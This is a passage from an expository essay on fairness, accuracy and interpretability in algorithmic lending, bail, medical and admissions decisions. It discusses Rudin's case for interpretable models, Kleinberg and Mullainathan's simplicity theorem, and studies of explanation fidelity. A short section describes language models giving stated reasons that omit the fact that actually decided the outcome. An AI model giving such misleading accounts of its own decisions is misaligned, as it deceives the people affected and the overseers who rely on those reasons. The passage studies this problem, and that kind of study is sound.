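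In the lending example, moving one of the 70 loans from group A to group B reduces repayments by 0.2 and narrows the gap in loans by 2. If both functions are straight lines, the lender should split the loans equally if it values narrowing the gap by one loan at more than 0.1 repayments, and should otherwise pick the best applicants. It would prefer a compromise, such as 30 loans to group B, only with a curved function, under which the first reductions in the gap matter more than later ones.

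The theorem doesn't supply the weights, which Kinney says need a moral argument. The form of the sum is also open to dispute, because someone who thinks a racial gap above a certain size is unacceptable, however much it improves accuracy, may reject the idea of trading one aim against the other. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans about automated decisions in insurance, hiring, prison sentencing and mortgages, and found that the trade-offs they preferred depended heavily on the setting. Weights that seem reasonable for a lender may therefore be unacceptable to the people a court sentences.

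## What interpretability means and whether it costs accuracy

A borrower may accept how a lender weighs fairness against accuracy and still want to know why it turned her down. Premise 6 is that the people an algorithm affects still get the explanation and hearing they are due. The law partly determines what they are due, but an organisation first has to know what kinds of explanation it could give and whether giving them would make its predictions less accurate.

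### Four requests after a loan refusal

Suppose an online lender refuses a woman's application for an $8,000 loan. Its software gives each applicant points and approves anyone with at least 60. She scored 56, after losing 15 points for a late payment and 5 for her credit card balance. She or a regulator might ask the lender for four things.

| Request | What the lender could provide | What this leaves out |
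|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to follow | The full list of points | Whether the lender had the right facts about her |
| A reason for this decision | "The late payment counted most against you" | How she could get the loan, since she can't undo a late payment |
| Advice on what would change it | "Pay off your card and you will qualify" | The late payment, which might be an error worth disputing |
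| Access for auditors | Permission for a regulator to run the software on past applications | Anything about her own case |

The main reason for the refusal is the late payment, but the useful advice is about the credit card. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* similarly distinguishes measuring how much each variable contributed to a refusal from finding how far the applicant's details would have to change to reverse it.

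A lender could meet the last three requests with a model that nobody can follow, by running it many times with slightly different details. It could also keep a simple model secret. COMPAS may be a simple model that its owner keeps secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that its documentation suggests people could follow the model if the owner published it. Borrowers, loan officers and regulators need different things, so *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2020) classifies explanations by who will use them and for what purpose.

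### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

An interpretable model is a model a person can follow directly, such as a points table. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Two popular methods are LIME, which fits a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour around a single case, and SHAP, which estimates how much each variable contributed to a prediction. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, and that post-hoc explanations of a black box (a model that is secret or too complicated to follow) are a poor substitute.

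A post-hoc explanation can't match a black-box model perfectly. If it did, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. If the two agree in 90% of cases, a defendant can't tell whether his own case is in the other 10%.

An explanation can reproduce a model's predictions and still cite facts that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race. A rule about race could reproduce many of the model's predictions, and a defendant given that rule as an explanation could wrongly conclude that he scored badly because he is Black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake when it fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. The criticism doesn't affect ProPublica's figures on error rates, because calculating them doesn't require knowing how COMPAS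 works.

Complicated tools also give clerks more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS uses more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their data (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). With five facts, the figure would be about 5%. Rudin also reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it properly.

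Rudin calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and number of arrests. Many different models usually fit a limited number of past cases almost equally well. Rudin calls these models the Rashomon set and argues that a large, varied set probably contains at least one simple model. According to Fazelpour, requiring an interpretable model reduces accuracy only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

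This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists. Rudin admits that finding one can take a lot of computation and skilled staff. However, the search can have other benefits. When Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, while understanding the results and correcting the data led to much larger improvements. Rudin therefore proposes that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

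### A risk score in five lines

The points below come from Ustun and Rudin's *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) and are used to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| At least 2 prior arrests | 1 |
| At least 5 prior arrests | 1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | 1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | 1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

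The total converts to a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(1 − score))

A score of 0 means a risk of 27%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73%. Suppose a man of 30 has five prior arrests, none of them under a local ordinance. He scores 2, which means a risk of 73%. If he shows that one of the arrests was of someone else with the same name, his score falls to 1 and his risk to 50%. He can work this out on paper before he challenges the record. The table is coarse, because removing the fifth arrest lowers his risk by 23 percentage points but removing two more would not change it.

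An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the lines and the points. It searches whole-number weights from −10 to 10 for the table that minimises

prediction error + λ × number of lines

A line stays in the table only if it reduces the error by more than λ, so a higher λ produces a shorter table. According to Rudin, rounding the weights of an ordinary regression, as the PSA's developers appear to have done, tends to give less accurate tables.

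Rudin also describes a model with three rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS in Broward County. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Reading these rules in order can still mislead. For a man of 19 with five prior offences, the first rule applies, so his age and sex look like the reason for the prediction. But the third rule would give a woman of 50 with his record the same prediction. *No silver bullet* argues that people often can't find correct and concise reasons by inspecting an interpretable model, though a computer can find them quickly for rule lists and decision trees.

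*Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* objects more broadly that risk is only one part of a judge's decision. A defendant who can check every point of his risk score against a public table may still not know why the judge jailed him.

### How much accuracy simple models lose

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, including Rudin, 2020) compared interpretable and conventional machine-learning models on 1,956 criminal records from Broward County and about 250,000 from Kentucky. The models predicted six kinds of reoffending over six months and over two years. The best interpretable model's AUC was always within 0.026 of the best conventional model's, and in Kentucky always within 0.015.

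However, the best interpretable models were usually not short tables. Many were additive models, which calculate a score as

score = f₁(age) + f₂(prior arrests) + f₃(current charge) + …

A person can look at each curve f separately. One additive model for Kentucky used 14 facts and 28 cut-offs, which is harder to take in than five lines. RiskSLIM's short tables did worse in Kentucky than the other interpretable models, and one of them predicted general reoffending over two years slightly less well than the PSA. Interpretable models therefore differ in accuracy as well as in how easily a defendant could use them.

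The results for credit are mixed. Rudin reports that in a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, interpretable models predicted default as well as black boxes. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that interpretable models with only 10 variables performed comparably to a black box on data from the lender Lending Club, although the researchers used a black box to help choose the 10. But *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods in which combining many models consistently raised the AUC by 0.03 to 0.05. Regulated lenders still mostly use logistic regression, partly because regulators accept it.

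How much accuracy is lost also depends on how the organisation will use the predictions. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained models to identify expensive homes in King County, Washington, and Portuguese students at risk of failing. They assumed that tax assessors could inspect 25% of homes and that schools could tutor 25% of students.

| | Best black box | Best interpretable model |
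|---|---|---|
| Students: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Students: correct among the top 25% | 77% | 77% |
| Homes: all predictions correct | 89% | 88% |
| Homes: correct among the top 25% | 85% | 78% |

If assessors used the black box to choose 1,000 homes to inspect, about 850 would be expensive, compared with about 780 if they used the best interpretable model. The difference in overall accuracy is much smaller because overall accuracy also counts all the cheap homes that any model can rule out.

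Recent benchmarks are less favourable to the simplest models. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods across many datasets using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Its best linear models were rated 919, against 1,569 for a neural network called RealMLP. Under the usual Elo formula, the neural network would win about 98% of direct comparisons. Elo ignores the size of each win, however, so the linear models may have lost by small margins on many datasets. Linear models are also a weaker test of Rudin's claim than additive ones. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model, was among the best at predicting numerical outcomes.

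*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an additive model with a black box and finds some evidence against Rudin's position. The black box had an AUC of 0.917 and the additive model 0.900, so the black box would rank 17 more pairs correctly out of every 1,000. Post-hoc explanations recovered most of what the additive model would have shown. During development, however, the researchers caught a coding mistake that could reverse every LIME explanation. An organisation that uses post-hoc explanations therefore has to check the explanation software as well as the model.

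The gap may be growing. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on many artificial datasets. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites evidence that one of them, TabPFN 2.5, substantially outperforms carefully tuned decision-tree models. It also reports that an earlier version, TabPFN v2, has no built-in way to explain its predictions. Researchers have begun to find recognisable steps inside such models, according to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), but those findings would be of little use to a rejected borrower.

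### Why the loss is larger with images and text

A court file contains facts that people have already chosen because they seemed relevant. The number of prior arrests, for example, summarises years of events in one figure, and more arrests nearly always mean a higher risk. A model that adds up a few such facts can capture most of the predictive information in the file. The rest of the outcome depends largely on things the file omits, so a more complex model gains little accuracy.

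Simple models lose more accuracy when the meaning of one fact depends on several others. In the earlier lending example, frequent moves were a good sign for high earners and a bad one for low earners. An additive model can include a few pairs of interacting variables like these, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models are less accurate when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many variables.

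Images are an extreme case because one dark pixel in a scan means nothing until a model compares it with thousands of others, so nobody can write a useful points table for pixels. Speech and written text pose the same problem, since a word's meaning depends on the words around it. One solution is for people to turn the image into facts first, as the doctors did when they coded biopsies for the Hodgkin's disease study. Rudin describes another, a neural network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical heads and feathers from its training pictures. It was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. Some image models can therefore be partly interpretable, although a person still can't follow how the network calculates that two heads are alike.

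### The reasons a language model gives

A language model can write out easy-to-follow reasons for its answer, but they may not describe what produced it. To test them, researchers can change one detail and check whether the answer changes and whether the stated reasons include that detail. If changing the neighbourhood reverses 20 decisions but the neighbourhood appears in the stated reasons for only 5 of them, the reasons for the other 15 omit the deciding fact.

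The 2026 mortgage study by Agarwal and colleagues provides part of such a test, because its paired applications differed only in neighbourhood details. If a model gave an additional reason for denying the original, such as too much debt, that reason would have applied equally to the copy. An applicant who paid off the debt in response might still be at a disadvantage. The study covered only one kind of decision, so it can't show how often stated reasons mislead in general.

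*Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) proposes a safer use of language models, in which a model would choose which facts in a file to show an official, without summarising them or recommending a decision. The official could then check every fact against the file. The model could still mislead the official by choosing the wrong facts, but it couldn't invent any.

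### Whether clear models help people decide

Supporters of interpretable models expect them to help people follow good predictions and reject bad ones. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, but its predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation could affect the results.

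People who saw the formula that used two facts were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the black box that used eight. Following the predictions would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants.

The researchers also included apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, for which the model's predictions were far too high. In the first experiment, people who could see the formula were less likely to correct these errors than people who couldn't, probably because the formula distracted them from the odd layout. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared. In another experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the formula corrected the model's errors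 better than in the earlier experiments. A court could easily do both by flagging unusual cases and asking judges for their own estimate first.

These participants were members of the public, but Bell and colleagues got similar results with people who worked in education or property. They asked 168 people in each field to predict a model's output and name its most important variable. They found no clear difference in how well participants did this with black boxes and with interpretable models, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing. Many assumed that the first question in a decision tree was the most important, which was often wrong. Every participant saw a list of the variables that mattered most overall, which made the black boxes easier to understand. The study measured whether people understood the models, not whether they could catch mistakes.

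Knowing what a model leaves out may be more useful than knowing its formula. Guo and Spiess cite a 2025 study that found that showing people which variables an algorithm uses helped them combine its advice with their private information. This supports Rudin's point about judges who don't know that COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the charge.

Guo and Spiess ran a simulation using data on about 1,500 homes in Minneapolis–St Paul. Choosing up to 10 facts to suit each home cut the simulated decision-makers' losses by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home, and it also did better than showing all 43 facts. The decision-makers were mathematical models, not people, but the result fits the evidence that too much information can make decisions worse.

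### Accuracy and understanding in medicine

Doctors already prescribe treatments they can't fully explain. They used aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium steadies moods. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that patients care more about whether a treatment works than about why. He calls a general preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice".

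Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply that an accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if the doctor acts on it. They cite research suggesting that people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when it seems opaque. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of cases, a black box in 90% and a more interpretable system in 87%. If doctors follow the black box in a random half of cases and use their own judgement in the rest, they will be right 85% of the time. If they follow the interpretable system in a random 90% of cases, they will be right about 86% of the time, so the less accurate system leads to more correct diagnoses.

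The calculation depends on doctors following the clearer system more often, which did not happen in the apartment experiments. It also applies only when the system assists a doctor, because the black box would be right in 90% of cases if the hospital let it decide alone. The strongest argument for a less accurate system is therefore weaker when the system replaces the doctor than when it assists one, though a patient may still want reasons that the doctor can discuss.

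The comparison with aspirin has a limit too. Doctors trust aspirin because trials showed that it works, and hospitals could also run trials of a black box. But a pill has the same contents in every hospital, while a model may depend on details of the place where it was trained. Rudin describes a neural network that based its diagnoses partly on the word "portable", which appeared on X-ray images to label the type of machine. A hospital with different machines could get much worse results, and a trial at the first hospital might not reveal the problem. With an interpretable model, staff could look for such clues before using it. A hospital that prefers a black box needs to test it on its own patients, and again whenever its equipment changes.

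Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate. They argue that organisations should choose openly between accuracy and interpretability instead of relying on post-hoc explanations, which they call "fool's gold". When a model is used to detect cancer on scans, a large gain in accuracy may well justify choosing one that nobody can understand. The gain is much smaller in bail decisions, because the best interpretable models predict reoffending almost as well as black-box models. Defendants also have a stronger need than patients do to check the facts that count against them.

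## Whether simple rules are fairer

A short table that lets a defendant add up his own points is not necessarily fairer to him than a model nobody can follow. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under certain assumptions, every simple rule has a more complex alternative that is more accurate and fairer to a disadvantaged group. They also prove that simplifying a rule creates a reason to discriminate where there was none before.

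### A college that stops reading essays

Suppose a college receives 200 applications, half from an advantaged group, A, and half from a disadvantaged group, D. The function f gives each applicant's true merit, which depends on grades and an essay.

| Grades | Essay | f | Applicants from A | Applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Strong | Weak | 7 | 30 | 20 |
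| Weak | Strong | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| Weak | Weak | 1 | 10 | 40 |

Group membership has no effect on f, so two applicants with the same grades and essay are equally good. D is at a disadvantage only because fewer of its members have the combinations with a high f. Kleinberg and Mullainathan require this pattern at every level. If μ(x, A) and μ(x, D) are the shares of all applicants who have features x and belong to each group, their disadvantage condition is:

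if f(x) > f(x′), then μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D)

The example meets the condition, since the ratio of A to D falls from 4 to 1.5, 0.67 and 0.25 down the table.

To save time, the college stops reading essays. Its applicants now fall into two cells, or sets of people the rule treats alike, and the college ranks the cells by average f. The 100 applicants with strong grades average 8.5, and 30% of them are from D. The 100 with weak grades average 2.5. The college fills its places from the top cell first, choosing at random if there are too few places for everyone in it.

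Kleinberg and Mullainathan call a rule simple if it groups together some applicants with different values of f and if each cell fixes certain facts and leaves the rest open, as in "strong grades, any essay". Short decision trees fit this definition, and so do rules that ignore some of the variables. A rule's efficiency is the average f of the people admitted, and its equity is the share of them who belong to D. One rule strictly improves on another if it is at least as good on both measures for every number of people the college might admit, and better on both for at least one such number.

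### Every simple rule has a better alternative

The college can improve its rule by admitting the 10 D applicants with both strengths first. If it has 50 places, it admits these 10 and a random 40 of the other 90 people with strong grades. This raises the average f from 8.5 to 8.67 and D's share from 30% to 38%. With 100 places or more, the change has no effect.

The general proof uses the same move. Take a cell that contains both groups and merges different values of f. Both groups include every type of applicant in the cell, so some D applicants have the highest f in it. Moving a few of them ahead of the rest of the cell raises both the average f and D's share among the applicants admitted early. The rest of the cell then has a slightly lower average f and fewer D applicants, but once the college has admitted the whole cell, the totals are the same as before.

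The proof is harder for rules in which every merged cell contains only A applicants or only D applicants. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that such a rule must rank some A applicants above D applicants with identical features. Moving a few of these D applicants up, moving a few of the A applicants down, or putting a few of both in a shared cell then improves both measures.

### How simplification creates a reason to discriminate

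Once the college stops reading essays, knowing an applicant's group can improve its estimate of f, which it could not do before. Among applicants with strong grades, 40 of the 70 from A also have a strong essay, but only 10 of the 30 from D do, so f averages 8.71 for the A applicants and 8.0 for the D applicants. A college that cared only about f would rank all 70 A applicants above the 30 from D. If it had 70 places, this would raise the average f of those admitted from 8.5 to 8.71 and cut D's share from 30% to zero.

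Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that this happens with any group-blind rule that merges applicants with different values of f. Because of the disadvantage condition, the A applicants in a merged cell are more concentrated among its better types, so their average is above the cell's and the D applicants' average is below it. Splitting the cell by group moves the A applicants up and the D applicants down, which makes the rule more accurate and less equitable.

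Group membership can even be more informative than any single real qualification. Suppose an applicant is qualified if they have at least two of three strengths, and each strength is independently present in 90% of A applicants and 10% of D applicants. If a college admits half of all applicants and can check only one strength, 91% of those it admits will be qualified. If it checks only their group, 97% will be. The gaps between groups in this example are extreme, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan use a similar example to show that the problem is possible.

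They compare simplification to stereotyping, which also groups different people together and treats them alike. The results therefore apply to human decisions too. A judge who thinks of defendants as "first offenders" or "regulars" is sorting them into cells, so the theorem gives no general reason to prefer judges to algorithms.

### The fairer rule uses group membership

The college's improved rule is more complex than the original, but it also treats the two groups differently. With 50 places, D applicants with both strengths are certain to get in, while A applicants with both strengths have a 44% chance. The table compares this rule with three others for 50 places.

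| Rule | Average f | D's share | Considers group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays | 8.5 | 30% | No |
| Ignore essays, but put D applicants with both strengths first | 8.67 | 38% | Yes |
| Read every essay and rank by f | 10 | 20% | No |
| Read every essay, but reserve 30% of places for D | 9.7 | 30% | Yes |

Reading every essay makes the college as accurate as possible but reduces D's share, so more information is not enough to produce the improvement the theorem describes. The proof confirms this, because it moves D applicants ahead of identical A applicants whenever it starts from a group-blind simple rule.

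Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that they allow this, mainly to repair the harm that simplification does to D. They also point out that the groups could be regions or types of school instead of races, and admissions offices often take both into account. They argue that even where the law forbids considering group membership, lawmakers need to know the ban's disadvantages.

The conclusion is quite different for a college that can't consider group membership. Each row of the applicant table has 50 people, and D's share of them rises by 20 percentage points each time f falls by 3. For any group-blind rule, then,

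D's share (in %) = 20 + (20/3) × (10 − average f)

For each additional point of average f, D loses almost 7 percentage points, so no group-blind rule can beat the simple one on both measures. If the college must be group-blind, ignoring essays puts it on the fairness-accuracy frontier. With other numbers, a group-blind rule may improve on both measures, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one does.

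Kleinberg and Mullainathan call it misleading to think that a rule can become fairer by leaving out a fact on which D does badly. They are right if the college can use the improved rule. If that rule is unlawful, ignoring essays does make admissions fairer in this example, because D gets 30% of the places instead of 20%. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (2026) builds on the same idea by combining a high-performing model with a simpler one that uses only a few non-sensitive variables. Developers choose those variables by testing whether the simpler model is fair enough on past data, which is safer than assuming that any short list will be.

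The legal difficulty also arises outside this theorem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that when the fairness requirement is predictive parity, the best rules use a different threshold for each group.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem assumes that group membership adds no information about f once the college knows an applicant's features, which requires very complete records. Suppose D applicants with strong grades and weak essays earned their grades at worse schools, and their true f is 9 instead of 7. D applicants with strong grades would then average 9.33, compared with 8.71 for those from A. A college that ignored essays and cared only about f would have a reason to favour D.

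The disadvantage condition can also fail. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example in which A has the higher average overall (18.2 against 17.4 on a 100-point scale), but D has the higher average both among applicants with strong grades (82.5 against 72) and among those with weak grades (5.0 against 4.7). This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because fewer D applicants have strong grades, but those who do are more likely to have a strong essay too. Here, considering group membership helps D, and a simple rule that considers it cannot be strictly improved. Something similar could happen in a real college if people who get good grades despite a disadvantage tend to be unusually able.

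The function f must also measure what the college cares about. If f comes from a biased label, a more complex rule may reproduce the bias more closely. For example, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained hospital models to predict cost, and the model with fewer variables was better at finding sick patients and fairer to Black patients.

The theorem applies to rules that merge people into cells, and not all simple models do this. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes points-based scoring systems, which are common in credit and healthcare, as some of the easiest models to understand. These systems are linear formulas, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave as an open question because a linear formula can give every combination of facts its own score and so merge nobody.

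But many points tables do merge people. The PSA sorts defendants with very different records into six scores, and in New Mexico the share who missed court rose with each score. A more general version of the theorem covers any group-blind rule that sorts people into levels and ranks the levels by their average outcome, so it seems to apply to a table like the PSA if the other assumptions hold. It doesn't apply to an additive model that gives almost everyone a different score.

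*Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets* (2025) examined points tables for predicting reoffending and found that shorter tables varied less in fairness at a given level of performance, which leaves a developer less room to choose a fairer one. Tables within 1% of the best performance needed at least 14 lines. Five-line tables were possible only when that limit was loosened to 20%, and all of them rated African-Americans as higher-risk more often, by at least 18.7 percentage points.

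*No-Free-Fairness* (2026) proves a related result that needs no disadvantage condition. Suppose every table short enough for a court to use is wrong about at least 20% of people in one group. To equalise error rates, the court must also be wrong about at least 20% of everyone else, even if a short table could do much better for them.

### Measuring fairness by errors

Equity, as Kleinberg and Mullainathan define it, counts only how many places D gets. Sushant Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, objects that a perfectly accurate rule can then look unfair. Agarwal instead adds up mistakes, giving more weight to those that hurt D:

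unfairness = α × FN_D + β × FP_A + γ × FN_A + δ × FP_D

FN stands for good applicants the college rejects, FP stands for bad applicants it admits, and the letter shows their group. The weight α is at least as large as γ, and β is at least as large as δ. If all four weights are equal, improving fairness is the same as improving accuracy. If γ and δ are zero, only mistakes that hurt D count.

Agarwal proves that every group-blind simplification that merges people with different chances of success has an alternative that is more accurate and, by this measure, fairer. The alternative also gives D a larger share of places for at least one admission rate and never a smaller one. The proof doesn't need the disadvantage condition, so the result is much more general. It still assumes that group membership is irrelevant once the features are known, and it doesn't cover linear models.

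The proof again moves D applicants ahead of identical A applicants, but with Agarwal's measure the college may not need to do that. Suppose only applicants with both strengths count as good, and the college has 50 places. If it ignores essays, it will on average reject 5 of the 10 good applicants from D and 20 of the 40 from A, and give 25 places to people who are not good. If it reads every essay and ranks by f, it makes no mistakes. Ranking by f is therefore fairer by Agarwal's measure, although D's share of places falls from 30% to 20%.

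A D applicant with both strengths would probably agree with Agarwal, since reading the essays raises their chance of admission from 50% to 100%. Someone who wants the college to offset D's worse schooling has reason to care about D's share of places. Whether a group-blind college should read the essays depends on which of these measures is used.

### Removing the question about criminal records

One simplification in hiring seems to have harmed the people it was meant to help. "Ban-the-box" policies forbid employers to ask job applicants whether they have a criminal record. Supporters hoped to help people with past convictions, who are disproportionately Black in the United States. Kleinberg and Mullainathan describe a large field experiment by Agan and Starr, in which racial disparities in how often employers called applicants back increased significantly after places adopted these policies.

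A likely explanation is that employers began to use race to guess who had a criminal record. Suppose 90 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants have no record, and an employer wants to interview only people without one. With the question on the form, the employer interviews 90 white and 70 Black applicants. Without it, an employer who relies on group averages may interview all the white applicants and none of the Black ones, including the 70 who have no record but can no longer show it.

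The callbacks fit the theorem's prediction, though they can't show what employers were thinking. Some may have relied on exaggerated beliefs about Black applicants instead of accurate averages. Either way, hiding a fact from decision-makers is risky when they can still see or guess each person's group.

One advantage of letting an algorithm decide alone is that developers can withhold names and race from it, whereas a manager who reads an application usually sees the name. But this advantage is limited because other variables can stand in for race.

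### Whether simple rules are easier to audit

The best reply to Kleinberg and Mullainathan is that their theorem guarantees that a rule better than the simple one exists, but not that developers will find it. A real organisation doesn't know f. It has to choose between a short table and a complex model built from limited, flawed data, and the complex model may contain mistakes that nobody notices.

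If a table gives people points for living in a certain neighbourhood, anyone can see this and object. Kleinberg and Mullainathan quote Doshi-Velez and Kim, who argue that interpretability helps people check whether a model is fair. They add that more people may be able to take part in writing an interpretable rule. These are good reasons for a court to use a points table, even if a slightly fairer model is possible.

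But reading a rule reveals only what is in it. An auditor who reads the college's grades-only rule will find no mention of group membership or of the essays it ignores. Checking the results could be even more misleading. The admitted D applicants have an average f of 8.0, compared with 8.71 for those from A, so the auditor might conclude that the rule favours D. The auditor would have to read the essays to discover that the rule overlooks D's best applicants.

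Auditors also don't always need a simple model to detect bias. Researchers found racial bias in the hospital algorithm by comparing its scores with patients' later health, without having to follow its calculations. Simplicity is more useful for finding the cause of a problem and for letting people challenge their own scores. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), which develops readable rules for financial decisions, warns that simplification can discard information needed for equitable decisions. It recommends using such rules in addition to a fairness assessment.

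### Explanations that fit some groups worse

An organisation might use a complex model for its accuracy and a simple one only to explain it, but this can create a different inequality. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested four explanation methods on data about incomes, law students, intensive-care patients and criminal defendants. They measured fidelity, meaning how often the explanation's prediction matches that of the model it explains.

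The largest gap was in predictions of whether law students would pass the bar exam. When LIME explained a neural network, its fidelity for the worst-served racial group was 21 percentage points below average. If the explanations matched the model's predictions in 90% of all cases, they would match in only 69% of cases for that group. In the data on defendants, no group was more than 1 point below average. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

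Explanations that used fewer variables often had larger gaps. SHAP had no gaps when it used every variable, but it did when it was limited to a few. People usually want short explanations, so tests of full-length ones may understate the problem. Training the explanations to work well for every group reduced some gaps but did not reliably remove them.

These gaps can also mislead auditors. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, but a simple explanation of the model predicts approval for 60% of men and 50% of women. An auditor who studies only the explanation will see a 10-point gap in approval rates instead of a 20-point one. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the missing part of the gap equals the difference between the explanation's average errors for the two groups. This supports Rudin's view that an organisation should use an interpretable model to make the decision,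 not to describe a black box. An organisation that keeps the black box should audit it directly and check the explanations separately for each group.

### Building rules that are both fair and interpretable

Developers can also require fairness and simplicity from the start. Bearth, Lechner and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning*, using Swiss data from 2003 on 64,262 unemployed people. Their rules assigned each person a programme, such as a computer course or vocational training, with the aim of maximising how many of the next 31 months that person would spend in work. They considered a rule fair if the programme it assigned did not depend on a person's sex or on whether they were Swiss.

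The table shows some of the rules they compared. Dependence is a statistic called Cramér's V, which is 0 if programme and group are unrelated and 1 if they are perfectly associated.

| Rule | Average months in work | Dependence on group |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' actual choices | 14.53 | 0.065 |
| Black box | 18.17 | 0.097 |
| Short tree without sex or nationality | 17.88 | 0.266 |
| Short tree adjusted for fairness | 17.88 | 0.077 |
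| Computer course for everyone | 17.87 | 0 |

The ordinary short tree used only age, past earnings and whether the person had a degree. Its choices still depended on group membership much more than the black box's did, because those three facts differ between the groups. So a rule can be simple and group-blind and still treat groups very differently. This comparison doesn't directly test Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem, because fairness here means equal access to each programme and the black box had more information.

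To make the tree fairer, Bearth and colleagues replaced each fact about a person with the person's rank within their own group. A tree might then split people at the bottom third of earnings for their group instead of at a fixed amount. Ranks are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted them back into francs and years, which gave each group its own thresholds. When many people had exactly the threshold value, the tree divided them at random between the two branches.

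The adjustment greatly reduced dependence on group and barely changed the average number of months in work. But this is weak evidence that rules can generally be made fairer with little loss of accuracy. Giving everyone a computer course did almost as well as either tree, so the trees had very little accuracy to lose. The simulation also ignored budgets and gave everyone a programme, whereas only about a quarter of these people had taken part in one, so the large advantage over caseworkers is not a fair measure of the caseworkers' judgement.

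Some people can also lose out even when the average outcome doesn't change. Compared with the ordinary tree, the fairness adjustment left about 5% of people better off and about 5% worse off. Those who lost most could expect about two fewer months in work. People in both groups tended to be older and to have lower past earnings than unaffected people, so the adjustment mostly redistributed opportunities among people who already had weaker prospects.

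The adjusted tree is easy to read, but its first two questions are about sex and nationality. A Swiss man and a foreign woman with the same age, earnings and qualifications may get different courses. If she asks why, the employment office can answer briefly and accurately, but the answer will have to include her sex and nationality.

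## The right to an explanation and to a human decision

Even if an office can explain a decision in one sentence, it may still owe the person a hearing, which is the other half of premise 6. The foreign woman whose course depends on her sex and nationality could object that nobody asked what she wanted to do, and that under the rule the office judges her by how other women did.

It's only fair to test such objections against what people would get without the algorithm. Suppose a court holds video bail hearings that last less than five minutes, like those in the mid-Atlantic city. Its judges decide from a short report, often disagree about similar cases and give no reasons. An algorithm would predict missed court dates more accurately than the judges and treat groups no worse. The court might still wrong the man arrested for burglary by letting the algorithm decide.

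### Individual consideration

One argument for a human decision is that the state owes people attention to their own circumstances before it jails them. A points table will count a missed hearing against a defendant even if he missed it because he was in hospital.

A judge in a hurry may also give a case little individual attention. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, including Rudin, 2026) examined how far magistrates tailor bail decisions to the individual. It covered 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then chose between a personal bond, which requires no payment up front, and a secured bond, which does. The researchers fitted a decision tree with at most five questions in a row to each magistrate's choices. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at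 least 85% of the decisions.

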